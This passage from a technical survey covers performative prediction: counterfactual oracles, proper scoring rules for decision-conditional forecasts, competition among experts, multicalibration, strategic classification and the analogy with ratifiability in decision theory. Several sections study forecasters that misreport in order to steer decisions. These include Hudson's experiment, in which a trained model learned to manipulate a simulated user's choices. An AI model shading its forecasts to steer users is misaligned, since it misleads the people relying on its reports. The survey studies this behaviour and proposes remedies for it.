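Most earlier work on AI oracles tried to remove the forecast's influence altogether. In the *counterfactual oracle*, a design associated with Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper, the system predicts a world that its forecast cannot affect. Scoring such predictions requires some cases in which nobody acts on the forecast. For example, the operators could erase a small random share of the forecasts before anyone reads them, score only those for accuracy, and give the rest a constant score. The forecaster's score then never depends on what readers do, so an ordinary proper scoring rule again rewards honest forecasts.

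Readers get an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. In the coin example the system would announce 70 per cent, like the forecaster who ignores the feedback, and be four points too low. The newspaper would print the probability of a run if depositors had not read the newspaper. That can still be useful as a warning about where things were heading, but a reader who takes it as a forecast of what will happen now mistakes a private prediction for a public one. Erasing forecasts also has a drawback, because if the event is rare or each forecast is valuable, the operators may wait a long time for enough unread ones to learn from.

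### Forecasting each response separately

Forecasts often influence outcomes through a decision that somebody can observe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), proposes making one forecast for each possible decision. Suppose that a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50 per cent, and that a wave comes exactly when there is no distancing. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above 50 per cent prevents the wave and any other forecast leads to one. But the pair of forecasts "a wave without distancing, no wave with it" is correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

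Boeken and colleagues call a target *forecast-invariant* if the forecast has no further effect on the outcome once we know the decision $A$. They show that, if we know only which variables can influence which, we can count on this only if $A$ separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that every path of influence between them goes through $A$. Without that separation, a correct conditional forecast is not guaranteed to exist. The Covid example doesn't meet this condition if people also read the forecast and decide for themselves to stay at home. The credit example doesn't meet it either, even with a forecast for each interest rate, if applicants also change their payment habits to suit the model.

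Even if a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary scoring rule may not elicit it. Hudson gives a version of an example by Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker chooses the action with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 per cent for action A and 25 per cent for action B. An honest expert leads the decision maker to choose A and expects a logarithmic score of −0.693. An expert who instead forecasts 20 per cent for A, and reports B truthfully, leads the decision maker to choose B and expects a higher score of −0.562. The score is higher because B's outcome is easier to predict, and the false forecast for A is never tested because nobody tries A.

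Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when a decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike stops a single expert from gaining by misreporting. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility for cases in which the decision can depend on the forecast in any way. If the decision maker picks the hard-to-predict action whenever the forecast is accurate and the easy one whenever it is not, some misreport scores better than every accurate report. The expert may then gain by lying even about the action taken. Conditioning on the action guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but it does not give the expert a reason to report it.

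The simplest way to encourage honest forecasts is to pay the expert a share of the decision maker's success. In the example, the expert then earns more from A than from B, so has no reason to hide A's advantage, but also has no reason to state its chances exactly. Boeken and colleagues therefore add an accuracy bonus too small to make changing the decision worthwhile. If the expert earns 1 for a success plus 0.2 times an accuracy score between 0 and 1 (1 minus the squared loss), the expected earnings are $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.65$ for honesty and $0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.8125 \approx 0.41$ for the lie. The payer must know that the actions' expected payoffs differ by more than the bonus, and must be able to specify what counts as success. Specifying success may be easy for a marketing campaign, but Hudson objects that for general decisions it is one of the hardest parts of the problem, and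 that some outcomes might change what the decision maker wants.

Their other proposal is to charge the expert only for error and to stop rewarding predictability. In terms of the coin, the score would keep $(p - f(p))^2$ and drop $f(p)(1 - f(p))$. The forecaster who announces 83.3 per cent would then pay 0.0044 and get nothing in return, and the honest one would pay nothing. The payer can't observe $f(p)$, but can estimate the error from repeated outcomes. If $n$ outcomes follow the same report and $\hat p$ is the share of them that came out as 1, then

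$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p\,(1 - \hat p)}{n - 1}$$

equals the squared error on average. The second term removes the part of the gap that is due to chance. Two outcomes are enough. The estimate is then very noisy, but its average is right, which is all that an expert who maximizes the expected score cares about.

This works for a lender who gives the same estimate to many similar applicants, but not for an election or a bank run, which happens once. It also doesn't determine which honest forecast to give, because the newspaper's expert would face no penalty for announcing 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

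Boeken and colleagues also claim that their approach resolves the conflict between stability and optimality. If the decision separates the forecast from the outcome, and the model is flexible enough to match the true conditional probabilities, one fit gives a model that is both stable and optimal. The claim is correct for the loss they use, which counts only forecast error and so leaves out the variance that caused the conflict in the coin example. But a bank that loses money on every default still has a reason to prefer some outcomes to others, and this loss does not include it.

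### Experts in competition

Hudson has a remedy that requires neither a statement of what the decision maker wants nor repeated outcomes. It takes at least two experts, and each one's score is relative to the others'. If $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper score, $a$ the chosen action and $q_a$ the true distribution under it, then expert $i$ among $n$ expects

$$s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a).$$

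The experts' scores add up to zero. If an expert steers the decision maker toward an action whose outcome is easy to predict, the rivals can predict it more easily too, so the gain cancels out.

That removes the motive to steer, but somebody must also have a motive to correct a lie. Whether anyone does depends on the decision rule. Suppose the decision maker is *optimistic* and believes the most favourable forecast for each action.

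1. If one expert understates A at 20 per cent, the other can report the true 50. The optimistic decision maker chooses A, and the truthful expert outscores the liar by 0.22 on average under the logarithmic score.
2. If one expert overstates B at 60 per cent, the decision maker chooses B. The other expert, by reporting the true 25 per cent, wins by 0.25.

Any lie that would change the decision therefore gives a rival a chance to profit. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all experts are honest about it. Conversely, any rule that achieves this and is symmetric across outcomes, actions and experts must be zero-sum. Honest advice is therefore unlikely to arise by accident from other ways of paying experts.

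Under this result, the expert has no incentive either way to be honest about the actions not taken, since those forecasts are never scored. A decision maker who wants to know what the alternatives would have brought must sometimes choose at random, though only among acceptable actions. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to cover the choices the expert can influence. In Hudson's example, a professor picks a restaurant for lunch, and an expert whose forecasts distinguish only between restaurants can still influence the choice of dish. A search that halves the list at each step keeps long lists manageable.

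The most demanding assumption is that all the experts know the true probabilities. If they have different information, a rival may not recognize a lie, and Hudson leaves that case to future theory. Some experimental evidence comes from a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences mostly chose the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately let the training process adjust forecasts according to their effect on the user's choice.

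Without any intervention, the model became more accurate about the action that the user chose and less accurate about actions in general, because it had learned to influence the choice. The user's payoff soon stopped rising. When the model competed with a copy of itself, its accuracy improved on both measures and the user's payoff kept growing. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model undid the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive to manipulate alone.

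Competition with an *identical* copy, though, did about as well as removing the incentive. Hudson explains that the two methods produce nearly identical updates, so this form of competition is in effect the stop-gradient. The extra benefit came from disagreement between the two versions, which Hudson suspects led the user to try a wider range of actions. It is unknown whether this benefit would hold in a large system with real users.

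### What accuracy leaves out

The remedies so far change the forecaster's pay or training. Perdomo shows that a forecaster who can randomize can, in one sense, always make accurate forecasts, however the outcome responds to the announced number, even if it jumps. The result assumes that what the forecaster knows about each person does not change in response to the forecasts, so it does not cover applicants who rearrange their finances to improve their credit scores.

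His standard is *multicalibration*. It uses a fixed collection of tests, each a function $c(x, p)$ of a person's features $x$ and the forecast $p$. The forecasts pass if, for every test, the average of $c(x,p)\,(y - p)$ is close to zero, where $y$ is the outcome. With a constant test, this only requires forecasts to be right on average, which was the standard of the 1954 papers. With a test for each group of people at each forecast level, it requires, for example, that about 30 per cent of the people in each group who get a forecast of 30 per cent have the outcome.

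In the Covid example, no single number is an honest forecast, but the forecaster can randomize, announcing 50 per cent half the time and 50.1 per cent the other half. A wave follows every announcement of 50 per cent and none follows 50.1, so waves come half the time. The forecasts therefore pass any test that treats the two numbers as nearly the same, although a reader who noticed the difference could always predict whether a wave would come.

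The method for finding such forecasts starts from algorithms that predict a sequence of cases one at a time and keep their total error small on every test, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Because the guarantee holds against an adversary, it also holds when the public reacts to the forecasts. Perdomo shows how to turn a run of such an algorithm into one randomized predictor, whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ cases, the same rate as in ordinary learning problems where nobody reacts. Forecasters are therefore in a much better position than Morgenstern thought.

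But he also shows that these guarantees can be of little use. A predictor that passes every test in a class of models is performatively stable relative to that class, yet it can still have the highest performative risk of all. Suppose that announcing a probability $p$ that a coin will land on 1 makes the actual probability $0.5 + 0.75(p - 0.5)$. The only honest forecast is 50 per cent, because only then does the forecast match the resulting probability. Its expected squared loss is 0.25, the worst that any forecast can do here, and it explains none of the variation in the outcomes. Announcing 100 per cent makes the coin land on 1 in 87.5 per cent of tosses and halves the expected loss.

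Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the outcome is. If an outcome of 1 means that a patient takes a medicine, a doctor might prefer the overconfident forecast. If it means a bank run, a 50 per cent chance of a run is better than a predictable one, and an honest forecast of 10 per cent, where one exists, is better than both. The tests can't distinguish these cases, because they compare forecasts only with the outcomes that those forecasts produced. Perdomo points out that the resulting data would look exactly as if the outcomes had been drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone studying the data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was simply very good at predicting.

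## Best response or commitment

A bank that retrains takes its borrowers' behaviour as given, while a bank that minimizes performative risk expects its choice of model to change that behaviour. Which approach makes sense depends partly on the kind of game the bank and its borrowers are playing.

We can treat the learner and the population as two players. The learner chooses a model $\theta$, and the population chooses the data. The population's best response to $\theta$ is the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. A stable model and its data are a Nash equilibrium, because no other model has a lower loss on that data. A *Stackelberg leader* instead chooses first and openly, knowing that the other player will respond. A learner in that position compares models by their loss after the response, which is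 the performative risk, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe optimality as a Stackelberg equilibrium. The population doesn't need goals for this. The coin in the earlier example has none, and its "response" is just the rule that links its lean to the forecast.

### A two-by-two game

Suppose a video platform can rank videos either to sell advertising or to suit its users, who can visit either occasionally or daily. In each cell of the table, the first number is the platform's payoff and the second is the users'.

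| | Users visit occasionally | Users visit daily |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking sells advertising | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Ranking suits users | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The platform earns 1 more from the advertising ranking whatever the users do. Users visit occasionally if they expect that ranking, so the only Nash equilibrium is the top left cell, where the platform earns 1. But if the platform publicly commits to the ranking that suits users, they visit daily and the platform earns 2.

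The platform can do better still by committing to a lottery. Let $q$ be the probability that the ranking suits users on a given day, and suppose users know $q$ but must decide how often to visit before they see the day's ranking. They earn $q$ from daily visits and $1 - q$ from occasional ones, so they visit daily if $q$ is above one half. The platform then earns $3(1 - q) + 2q = 3 - q$, which is 2.49 at $q = 0.51$. At exactly one half the users are indifferent, and the platform earns 2.5 if they visit daily. The users then earn 0.5 instead of 1, so a commitment that benefits the leader can leave the followers worse off.

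Once users visit daily, the platform can see from its records that it would earn 3 instead of 2 by switching to the advertising ranking. It has to keep its commitment anyway, because if it switched, users would soon go back to visiting occasionally and it would earn 1.

### Publishing a rule that people will game

In *strategic classification*, an institution publishes a rule for sorting people, and people change their features to get a better result, as the applicants did in the credit-scoring simulation. Because the institution moves first, the standard solution is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the rule with the lowest loss once everyone has responded. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a performative optimum is defined the same way.

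For example, suppose that applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that only those who start at 50 or above will repay. Raising a score by a point takes one unit of effort and doesn't change the applicant's chance of repaying, and a loan is worth ten units. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 50, everyone who starts at 40 or above reaches it, and a tenth of all applicants get loans they will not repay. If the cutoff is 60, only those who start at 50 or above find it worth reaching, and the lender makes no mistakes.

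But the lender's records give it no reason to stay at 60. Nobody now has a score between 50 and 60, so a cutoff of 51 would sort the current scores equally well. If the lender switched to 51, everyone who starts at 41 or above would reach it, and nine applicants in a hundred would get loans in error. The cutoff of 60 also makes creditworthy applicants who start between 50 and 60 spend effort to get loans they deserved anyway.

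### Who moves first

The lender leads in this example because its cutoff stays in place long enough for applicants to respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. They call a decision-maker *proactive* if it updates more slowly than people adapt and *reactive* if it updates faster.

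Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. But if the operators retrain the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, each new batch of emails spends most of the week facing a filter trained on that batch. The spammers are then the leaders, and they do best to choose emails with the retraining in mind. Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have occasionally done something similar by switching off their apps together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and coming back.

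Zrnic and colleagues prove that each side can become the leader in this way. If the performative risk is convex, a proactive decision-maker can approach the optimal loss with the derivative-free method. A reactive decision-maker needs only ordinary gradient descent, and the outcome approaches the one people would choose as leaders. Both results assume that the two speeds differ greatly and that people learn to do as well on average as the best fixed choice would have done.

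Leading isn't always an advantage. The man in Damascus would not want to announce his city in advance. Both sides can even prefer that the applicants lead. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts an outcome $y$ as $\theta x$, where the feature $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and $y$ equals $x$ plus noise. Applicants want high predictions and can raise $x$ by up to 2 without affecting $y$. If they all raise it by $m$, the bank's best coefficient is $1/(1 + m^2)$, and each applicant's prediction rises by $m/(1 + m^2)$.

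| | Increase in $x$ | Bank's coefficient | Applicants' gain | Bank's loss from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the bank leads, applicants respond to any positive coefficient by raising $x$ as far as they can. The best the bank can do is then 0.2, with a model that is both stable and optimal. But both sides do better if the applicants lead, because applicants who expect a refit raise $x$ less so that the bank keeps relying on the feature.

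The regression in this example has no constant term. If it had one, the bank could subtract the average increase and lose nothing. Zrnic and colleagues also study a logistic regression where only the people the classifier ought to reject can change their features. No constant can undo that kind of gaming, and again neither side does worse when the people being classified lead.

A more serious limitation is that the applicants have to act together. If one of them raised $x$ by 2 while the others stopped at 1, that applicant would gain 1 instead of 0.5 and would hardly affect the coefficient. If everyone reasoned this way, they would all return to 2 and gain 0.4. The paper treats people's behaviour as a collective choice, which fits the drivers better than the loan applicants. A bank that refits quickly while each applicant responds alone will probably end up with the stable model.

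### Populations that adapt slowly

People's adjustment may also be only partly complete when the next model arrives. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the old one as well as on the model. In one version, a share $\delta$ of the population catches up with the current model in each round:

$$d_t = (1 - \delta)\,d_{t-1} + \delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t).$$

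In another setting, several groups hear about each new model after different delays. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes a case where the mix of groups in the population changes with the model's accuracy on each group.

Brown and colleagues assume that the data distribution eventually settles if the learner keeps using the same model, whichever model that is. A *stable pair* is a model and a distribution such that the distribution does not change while that model is in use, and no other model has a lower loss on it. The optimal model is the one with the lowest loss on the distribution it eventually leads to.

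This definition of optimality ignores the losses incurred before the coin settles. Take the coin with $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and let $\delta = 0.1$, so that the coin's lean moves a tenth of the way to its new value in each round. Suppose the forecaster has used the stable value, 0.25, for a long time and now switches to the optimal one, 0.333. In the first round the loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.1933, because the coin has hardly moved. The loss stays above its old level for nine rounds, and only in round 22 does the total since the switch fall below what the stable value would have given. A forecaster who expects to use the model for fewer than 22 rounds therefore does better to keep the stable value.

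Slow adaptation also makes retraining less reliable. Suppose each outcome is 1 plus $\varepsilon$ times the last outcome plus $\varepsilon$ times the prediction. Refitting sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so the next outcome is 1 plus $2\varepsilon$ times the last one. Retraining therefore converges only if $\varepsilon$ is below one half, whereas under the original theorem any $\varepsilon$ below 1 would have been enough. In general, Brown and colleagues require $\varepsilon(1 + \beta/\gamma) < 1$.

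They also added three groups with different delays to the simulated credit market. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed one. Retraining only every third round, so that all the groups could catch up, narrowed the gap only to 2.09 per cent. The paper warns that there is no clear way to check whether a real population follows a fixed rule like the ones it assumes, and recommends reading the theorems as conditional statements.

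### Several learners at once

Banks, universities and map services have competitors whose models affect the same people. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies settings where each learner's data depend on all the learners' models. Travel times, for instance, depend on the routes that all the map services recommend.

They compare performatively stable equilibria with Nash equilibria of the game between the learners. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner does best on the data that the current models jointly produce, taking those data as given. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner takes its rivals' models as given but accounts for its own effect on the data. The name "Nash" is confusing here, because such a learner acts as a Nash player towards its rivals and as a leader towards the public.

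To compare the two, take two shops like the one in the earlier example, which gives a product shelf space $\theta$ at a cost of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and earns $y\theta$. Suppose that demand at each shop is

$$y = 1 + 0.2 \times (\text{own shelf space} - \text{rival's shelf space}),$$

so that extra space only takes customers from the rival. A shop can refit to the latest demand, or it can anticipate how its shelf space changes its own demand. The table shows the profits of shop A and shop B once both have settled.

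| | B refits | B anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| A refits | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.56 |
| A anticipates | 0.56, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.47 |

Each shop earns more by anticipating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both anticipate than if neither does. A single learner never loses by moving from a stable model to an optimal one, but two learners can both lose by doing so, because each ignores the harm it does to the other. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two equilibria compare in general.

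They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\beta_i\gamma_i}{\alpha}\right)^2} < 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the curvature of the losses, $\gamma_i$ is the sensitivity of learner $i$'s data to all the models together, and $\beta_i$ is the smoothness of its loss in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most $\rho$, which is 0.4 for the two shops. Because the sum runs over the learners, the condition is harder to meet in a crowded market. With four similar learners, each one's data can be only half as sensitive as a single learner's could be. Finding the Nash equilibrium requires stronger conditions.

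### When each description fits

A learner can lead only if it can keep a model in place even when another fits its own data better. A law, a contract or the expense of deploying a new model can ensure this. A team that automatically refits its model every night isn't leading, even if it started with the optimal model.

People also have to be able to see the commitment or learn about it from its effects. If the platform's users could not tell how it ranked videos, they would respond to the ranking they expected. Whatever they expected, the platform would earn more by selling advertising, so the result would be the Nash outcome again. An announcement isn't always necessary, since drivers can learn how a maker's cars behave by meeting enough of them on the road. But people adapt slowly this way, and the learner may have to accept higher losses for some time before it benefits from the commitment.

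The optimal model is therefore a reasonable target for an institution with a public, long-lasting rule, such as a university that announces its admission criteria years ahead. A stable model better describes where a lender will end up if it refits often and its many applicants respond individually to the current model. Neither describes a ride-sharing platform whose drivers coordinate, because the platform's pricing algorithm is then the follower.

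## Performative stability and ratifiability

A lender that refits its model often will probably end up with the stable model, but a rational lender might still have good reason to choose a different one. Philosophers have had a similar argument since the early 1980s about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best supposing one has made it. A stable model seems to pass this test, because it has the lowest loss supposing it is the model in use. If the two conditions match, the arguments over ratifiability also apply to the stable models that retraining leads to.

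### Evidential and causal value

Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how well things would probably go, given the news that one had done it. If $K$ stands for a state of the world and $u(A, K)$ for the value of doing $A$ in that state, the evidential value of an act is

$$V(A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\, u(A, K).$$

In Newcomb's problem, this favours taking one box if the agent thinks the predictor is accurate enough.

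Causal decision theory replaces $P(K \mid A)$ with $P(K)$, the agent's probability for the state itself, and requires the states to be things that the act cannot influence:

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\, u(A, K).$$

Taking both boxes then yields \$1,000 more than taking one, however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference as one between efficacy and auspiciousness. Taking one box is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce it.

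### Jeffrey's test

Newcomb's problem convinced Richard Jeffrey that his own evidential theory sometimes recommended the wrong act. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* he proposed a repair that avoided causal notions, which he distrusted. His slogan for it was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Jeffrey distinguished a final decision from the act that carries it out. People nearly always do what they have finally decided to do, but a stroke or a passing truck could prevent them. An agent can therefore ask, "Supposing that I have decided on A, would it be better to do A or B?" The decision is ratifiable if the answer is A.

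Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, goes through Jeffrey's main example, in which two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. The table gives one prisoner's payoffs as negative years in prison.

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Each prisoner sees their own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so the evidential value of silence is about −1 and that of confessing is about −4. Suppose a prisoner has finally decided to stay silent. That decision is already strong evidence that the other will stay silent, and Jeffrey assumes that whether the prisoner carries it out adds no further evidence. Confessing would then bring 0 and silence −1, so silence is not ratifiable. For a prisoner who has decided to confess, confessing brings −4 and silence −10, so confessing is ratifiable.

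Skyrms gives the test an exact form. Let $U(B \mid A)$ be the causal value of act $B$, calculated with the probabilities that the agent would have after learning that they will do $A$. Then $A$ is ratifiable if

$$U(A \mid A) \ge U(B \mid A) \quad \text{for every alternative } B.$$

### From acts to models

The decoupled risk $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)$ has the same two-argument form, where $\theta$ is the deployed model and $\varphi$ is a candidate. We define $U(\varphi \mid \theta) = -\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)$, so the value of $\varphi$ is minus its expected loss on the data that results from deploying $\theta$. Skyrms's condition then becomes $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \theta) \le \mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \varphi)$ for every $\varphi$, which is the definition of performative stability.

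| Decision theory | Performative prediction |
|---|---|
| Final decision $A$ | Deployed model $\theta$ |
| State of the world, given the decision | Data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ |
| Alternative act $B$ | Candidate model $\varphi$, scored on the current data |
| Ratifiable decision | Stable model |
| Evidential value $V(A) = U(A \mid A)$ | Minus the performative risk, $-\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$ |
| Decision with the highest evidential value | Optimal model |

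In the coin example, the only ratifiable decision is the stable value, 0.25. The optimal value, 0.333, is the best policy when judged in advance, counting its own effects.

The table is also consistent with the game theory in the last section. Skyrms calls ratifiability a single-agent equilibrium concept, and it corresponds to the Nash equilibrium. He also credits Walliser with pointing out in 1988 the connection between maximizing evidential value and the Stackelberg equilibrium.

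Definitions of regret differ in a similar way. Oesterheld and colleagues compare a forecaster's score with what the best forecast would have scored on the same outcomes. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when average forecast error does. In the coin example, the optimal forecaster has a regret of 0.0044 per toss by this measure, and the stable forecaster has none. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) instead compare the forecaster's score with what a different forecast would have scored on the outcomes that forecast would have produced. By this measure, the optimal forecaster has no regret, and the stable one has a regret of 0.0042 per toss.

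### Retraining in Newcomb's problem

In the version of Newcomb's problem by Bell and colleagues, one box pays $10p$ on average and both pay $5 + 10p$ under a policy that takes one box with probability $p$. Suppose that the agent has been using the policy $p$ and considers a candidate policy that takes one box with probability $r$. Judged by the current payoffs, the candidate would earn

$$r \cdot 10p + (1 - r)(5 + 10p) = 10p + 5(1 - r).$$

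The first term is the average content of the opaque box, which depends on the policy in use. The second is the money from the transparent box, which depends on the candidate. Whatever $p$ is, the candidate with the highest estimated earnings is $r = 0$, which always takes both boxes.

| Policy in use, $p$ | One box pays | Both boxes pay | The policy earns | Refitting chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
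| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that starts with $p = 1$ earns 10, sees that it could earn 15, refits to $p = 0$, and then earns 5, after which refitting changes nothing. The policy $p = 0$ is the only stable one and the only ratifiable one, but it is also the worst, because a policy's value is $5 + 5p$. Each unit increase in $p$ gains 5 because it adds 10 to the average content of the opaque box, but the agent refits to the current payoffs, which leave out that effect and show a loss of 5. The shop that retrained its way to zero shelf space made the same kind of mistake.

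This result depends on what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary learning problem can represent such a version. If the predictor were accurate enough, an agent that tracked its average winnings from each act would find that taking one box paid more and would learn to do so. Learning from experience leads to two-boxing when the prediction is based on the policy, because the act drawn from any given policy is then independent of what is in the box.

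### Policies that a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues extend the problem to agents that act repeatedly. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the next state and the reward also depend on the agent's whole policy.

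The paper studies *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. It treats the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward while that policy is in force.

When there is only one state, this is performative stability again. A candidate policy's value on the current data is the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities, so a policy does best on its own data exactly when it takes only the actions with the highest value on that data. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem gives no guarantee here, because it requires a strongly convex loss and this average is linear in the probabilities.

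Bell and colleagues prove a different result, which concerns where learning can end. It makes two assumptions.

1. In the long run, the learner almost always takes an action whose estimated value is at or near the highest.
2. If the learner's policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

Then, if the policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. Suppose the limiting policy sometimes took an action worse than another. The learner's estimates would come to reflect the difference, and it would take the worse action less and less often, so its policy could not have converged to that limit. The standard methods meet the second assumption if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

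A learner in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem can therefore converge only to taking both boxes, which is not the best policy. A strongly ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously, which they derive from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalization of the Brouwer theorem that applies to public forecasts. But a learner may not reach such a policy, and certain learners cannot converge at all in some environments, such as their version of *Death in Damascus*.

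The result is weaker for a learner that stops exploring. Its estimates are then accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, so the limit is only guaranteed to be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions the policy takes are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing. An agent that settled on one-boxing before finding out what two-boxing pays could keep earning 10.

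Stopping early isn't a general remedy, however. In another of their examples, there are two actions, and the rewards of both fall as the policy moves away from choosing them with equal probability. If $p$ is the probability of the first action, the rewards are $1 - 100(p - \tfrac12)^2$ for the first and $-100(p - \tfrac12)^2$ for the second, so the first is always better by 1. The best policy has $p = 0.505$ and an expected reward of about 0.5. It is not even weakly ratifiable, because it sometimes takes the second action. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and gets a reward of −24.

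The theorem does not apply to some learners because they assign values to whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a learner converges to the policy with the highest evidential value among those it considers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives their results as a reason to develop procedures that evaluate policies more directly.

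### Deliberation and retraining

Retraining moves step by step toward a ratifiable policy, and philosophers have described deliberation as a similar process. In Skyrms's account, an agent starts out unsure what they will do. If they lean toward taking one box, that is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, which changes the expected value of each act and therefore how they lean. Under his simplest rule, an act becomes more probable while its expected value exceeds the alternative's.

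A causal deliberator in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem who follows this rule compares $10p$ for one-boxing with $5 + 10p$ for two-boxing. Two-boxing is always ahead by 5, so $p$ falls to zero from any starting point. Repeated gradient descent on the current payoffs uses the same difference. With a step size of 0.04, it lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and so on to zero, while the agent's earnings fall from 10 to 9, 8 and finally 5.

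The outcome of evidential deliberation depends on what the agent learns by thinking. If the conditional probabilities stay fixed, an inclination to take one box reinforces itself. But Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that agents who know their own beliefs and desires learn nothing further about the prediction from the act itself. Evidential decision theory would then also recommend taking both boxes. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because the agent's self-knowledge acts like a tickle that reveals what the predictor saw.

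Skyrms showed that this can fail. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes his model, in which the gap between the two conditional probabilities of the million shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the gap is more than 0.001, since a gap of that size is worth \$1,000. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent will take both boxes, and suppose that the gap is $3.2q(1 - q)$, or 80 percentage points when $q$ is one half. An agent who starts at one half moves toward taking one box until $q$ is about 0.03 per cent, where the gap is 0.001, the two acts are tied, and deliberation stops without a decision. Only an agent who starts more than about 99.97 per cent sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of it.

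Huttegger objects that the agent has no good reason to stop thinking at that point, because the act still carries evidence that further reflection could uncover. In his own model the gap keeps shrinking even while the acts are tied, and deliberation ends in two-boxing. He limits the claim to agents who expect to be fully effective in carrying out their choices.

Once a bank knows which model produced its data, knowing which candidate model it is scoring adds no information about the data, so retraining resembles causal deliberation. But deliberation changes only the agent's beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, if the million is in the box, it stays there while the agent decides to take both boxes. In retraining, a bank's borrowers respond to each model it deploys, and an agent that retrains from $p = 1$ to $p = 0$ goes from earning 10 to earning 5.

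### Does a rational decision have to be ratifiable?

A proof by Skyrms supports the requirement for causal decision theorists. If an act remains ratifiable through the final stretch of deliberation, and the agent's beliefs change continuously, then that act has the highest causal value when the agent acts.

He also proves that agents who know themselves well enough must expect to choose a ratifiable act. Suppose that an agent knows that they will choose the act with the highest expected value on their final information, and knows which act that will be for each thing they might learn. Then they must give every unratifiable act a probability of zero. Similarly, a bank that knows it will refit until refitting changes nothing can rule out every model that isn't stable before it collects any data. If the optimal model isn't stable, the bank knows that it would abandon a plan to deploy and keep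 it.

But some problems have no ratifiable act. Skyrms describes a mean demon who predicts the agent's choice and penalizes an act only if he predicted it, by 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. Whichever act the agent decides on, the other then looks free. A lottery that gives the first act a probability of two thirds and the second one third would be ratifiable if lotteries cost nothing and the demon couldn't foresee the draw. Otherwise, Skyrms thinks an agent who foresees the problem may as well forget about ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected value. Neal finds the same kind of instability in a variant of Newcomb's problem with a second stage, where the agent can bet on whether the prediction was right. He considers it a fundamental difficulty for causal decision theory in that variant, though he expects it to be fairly rare in the standard problem.

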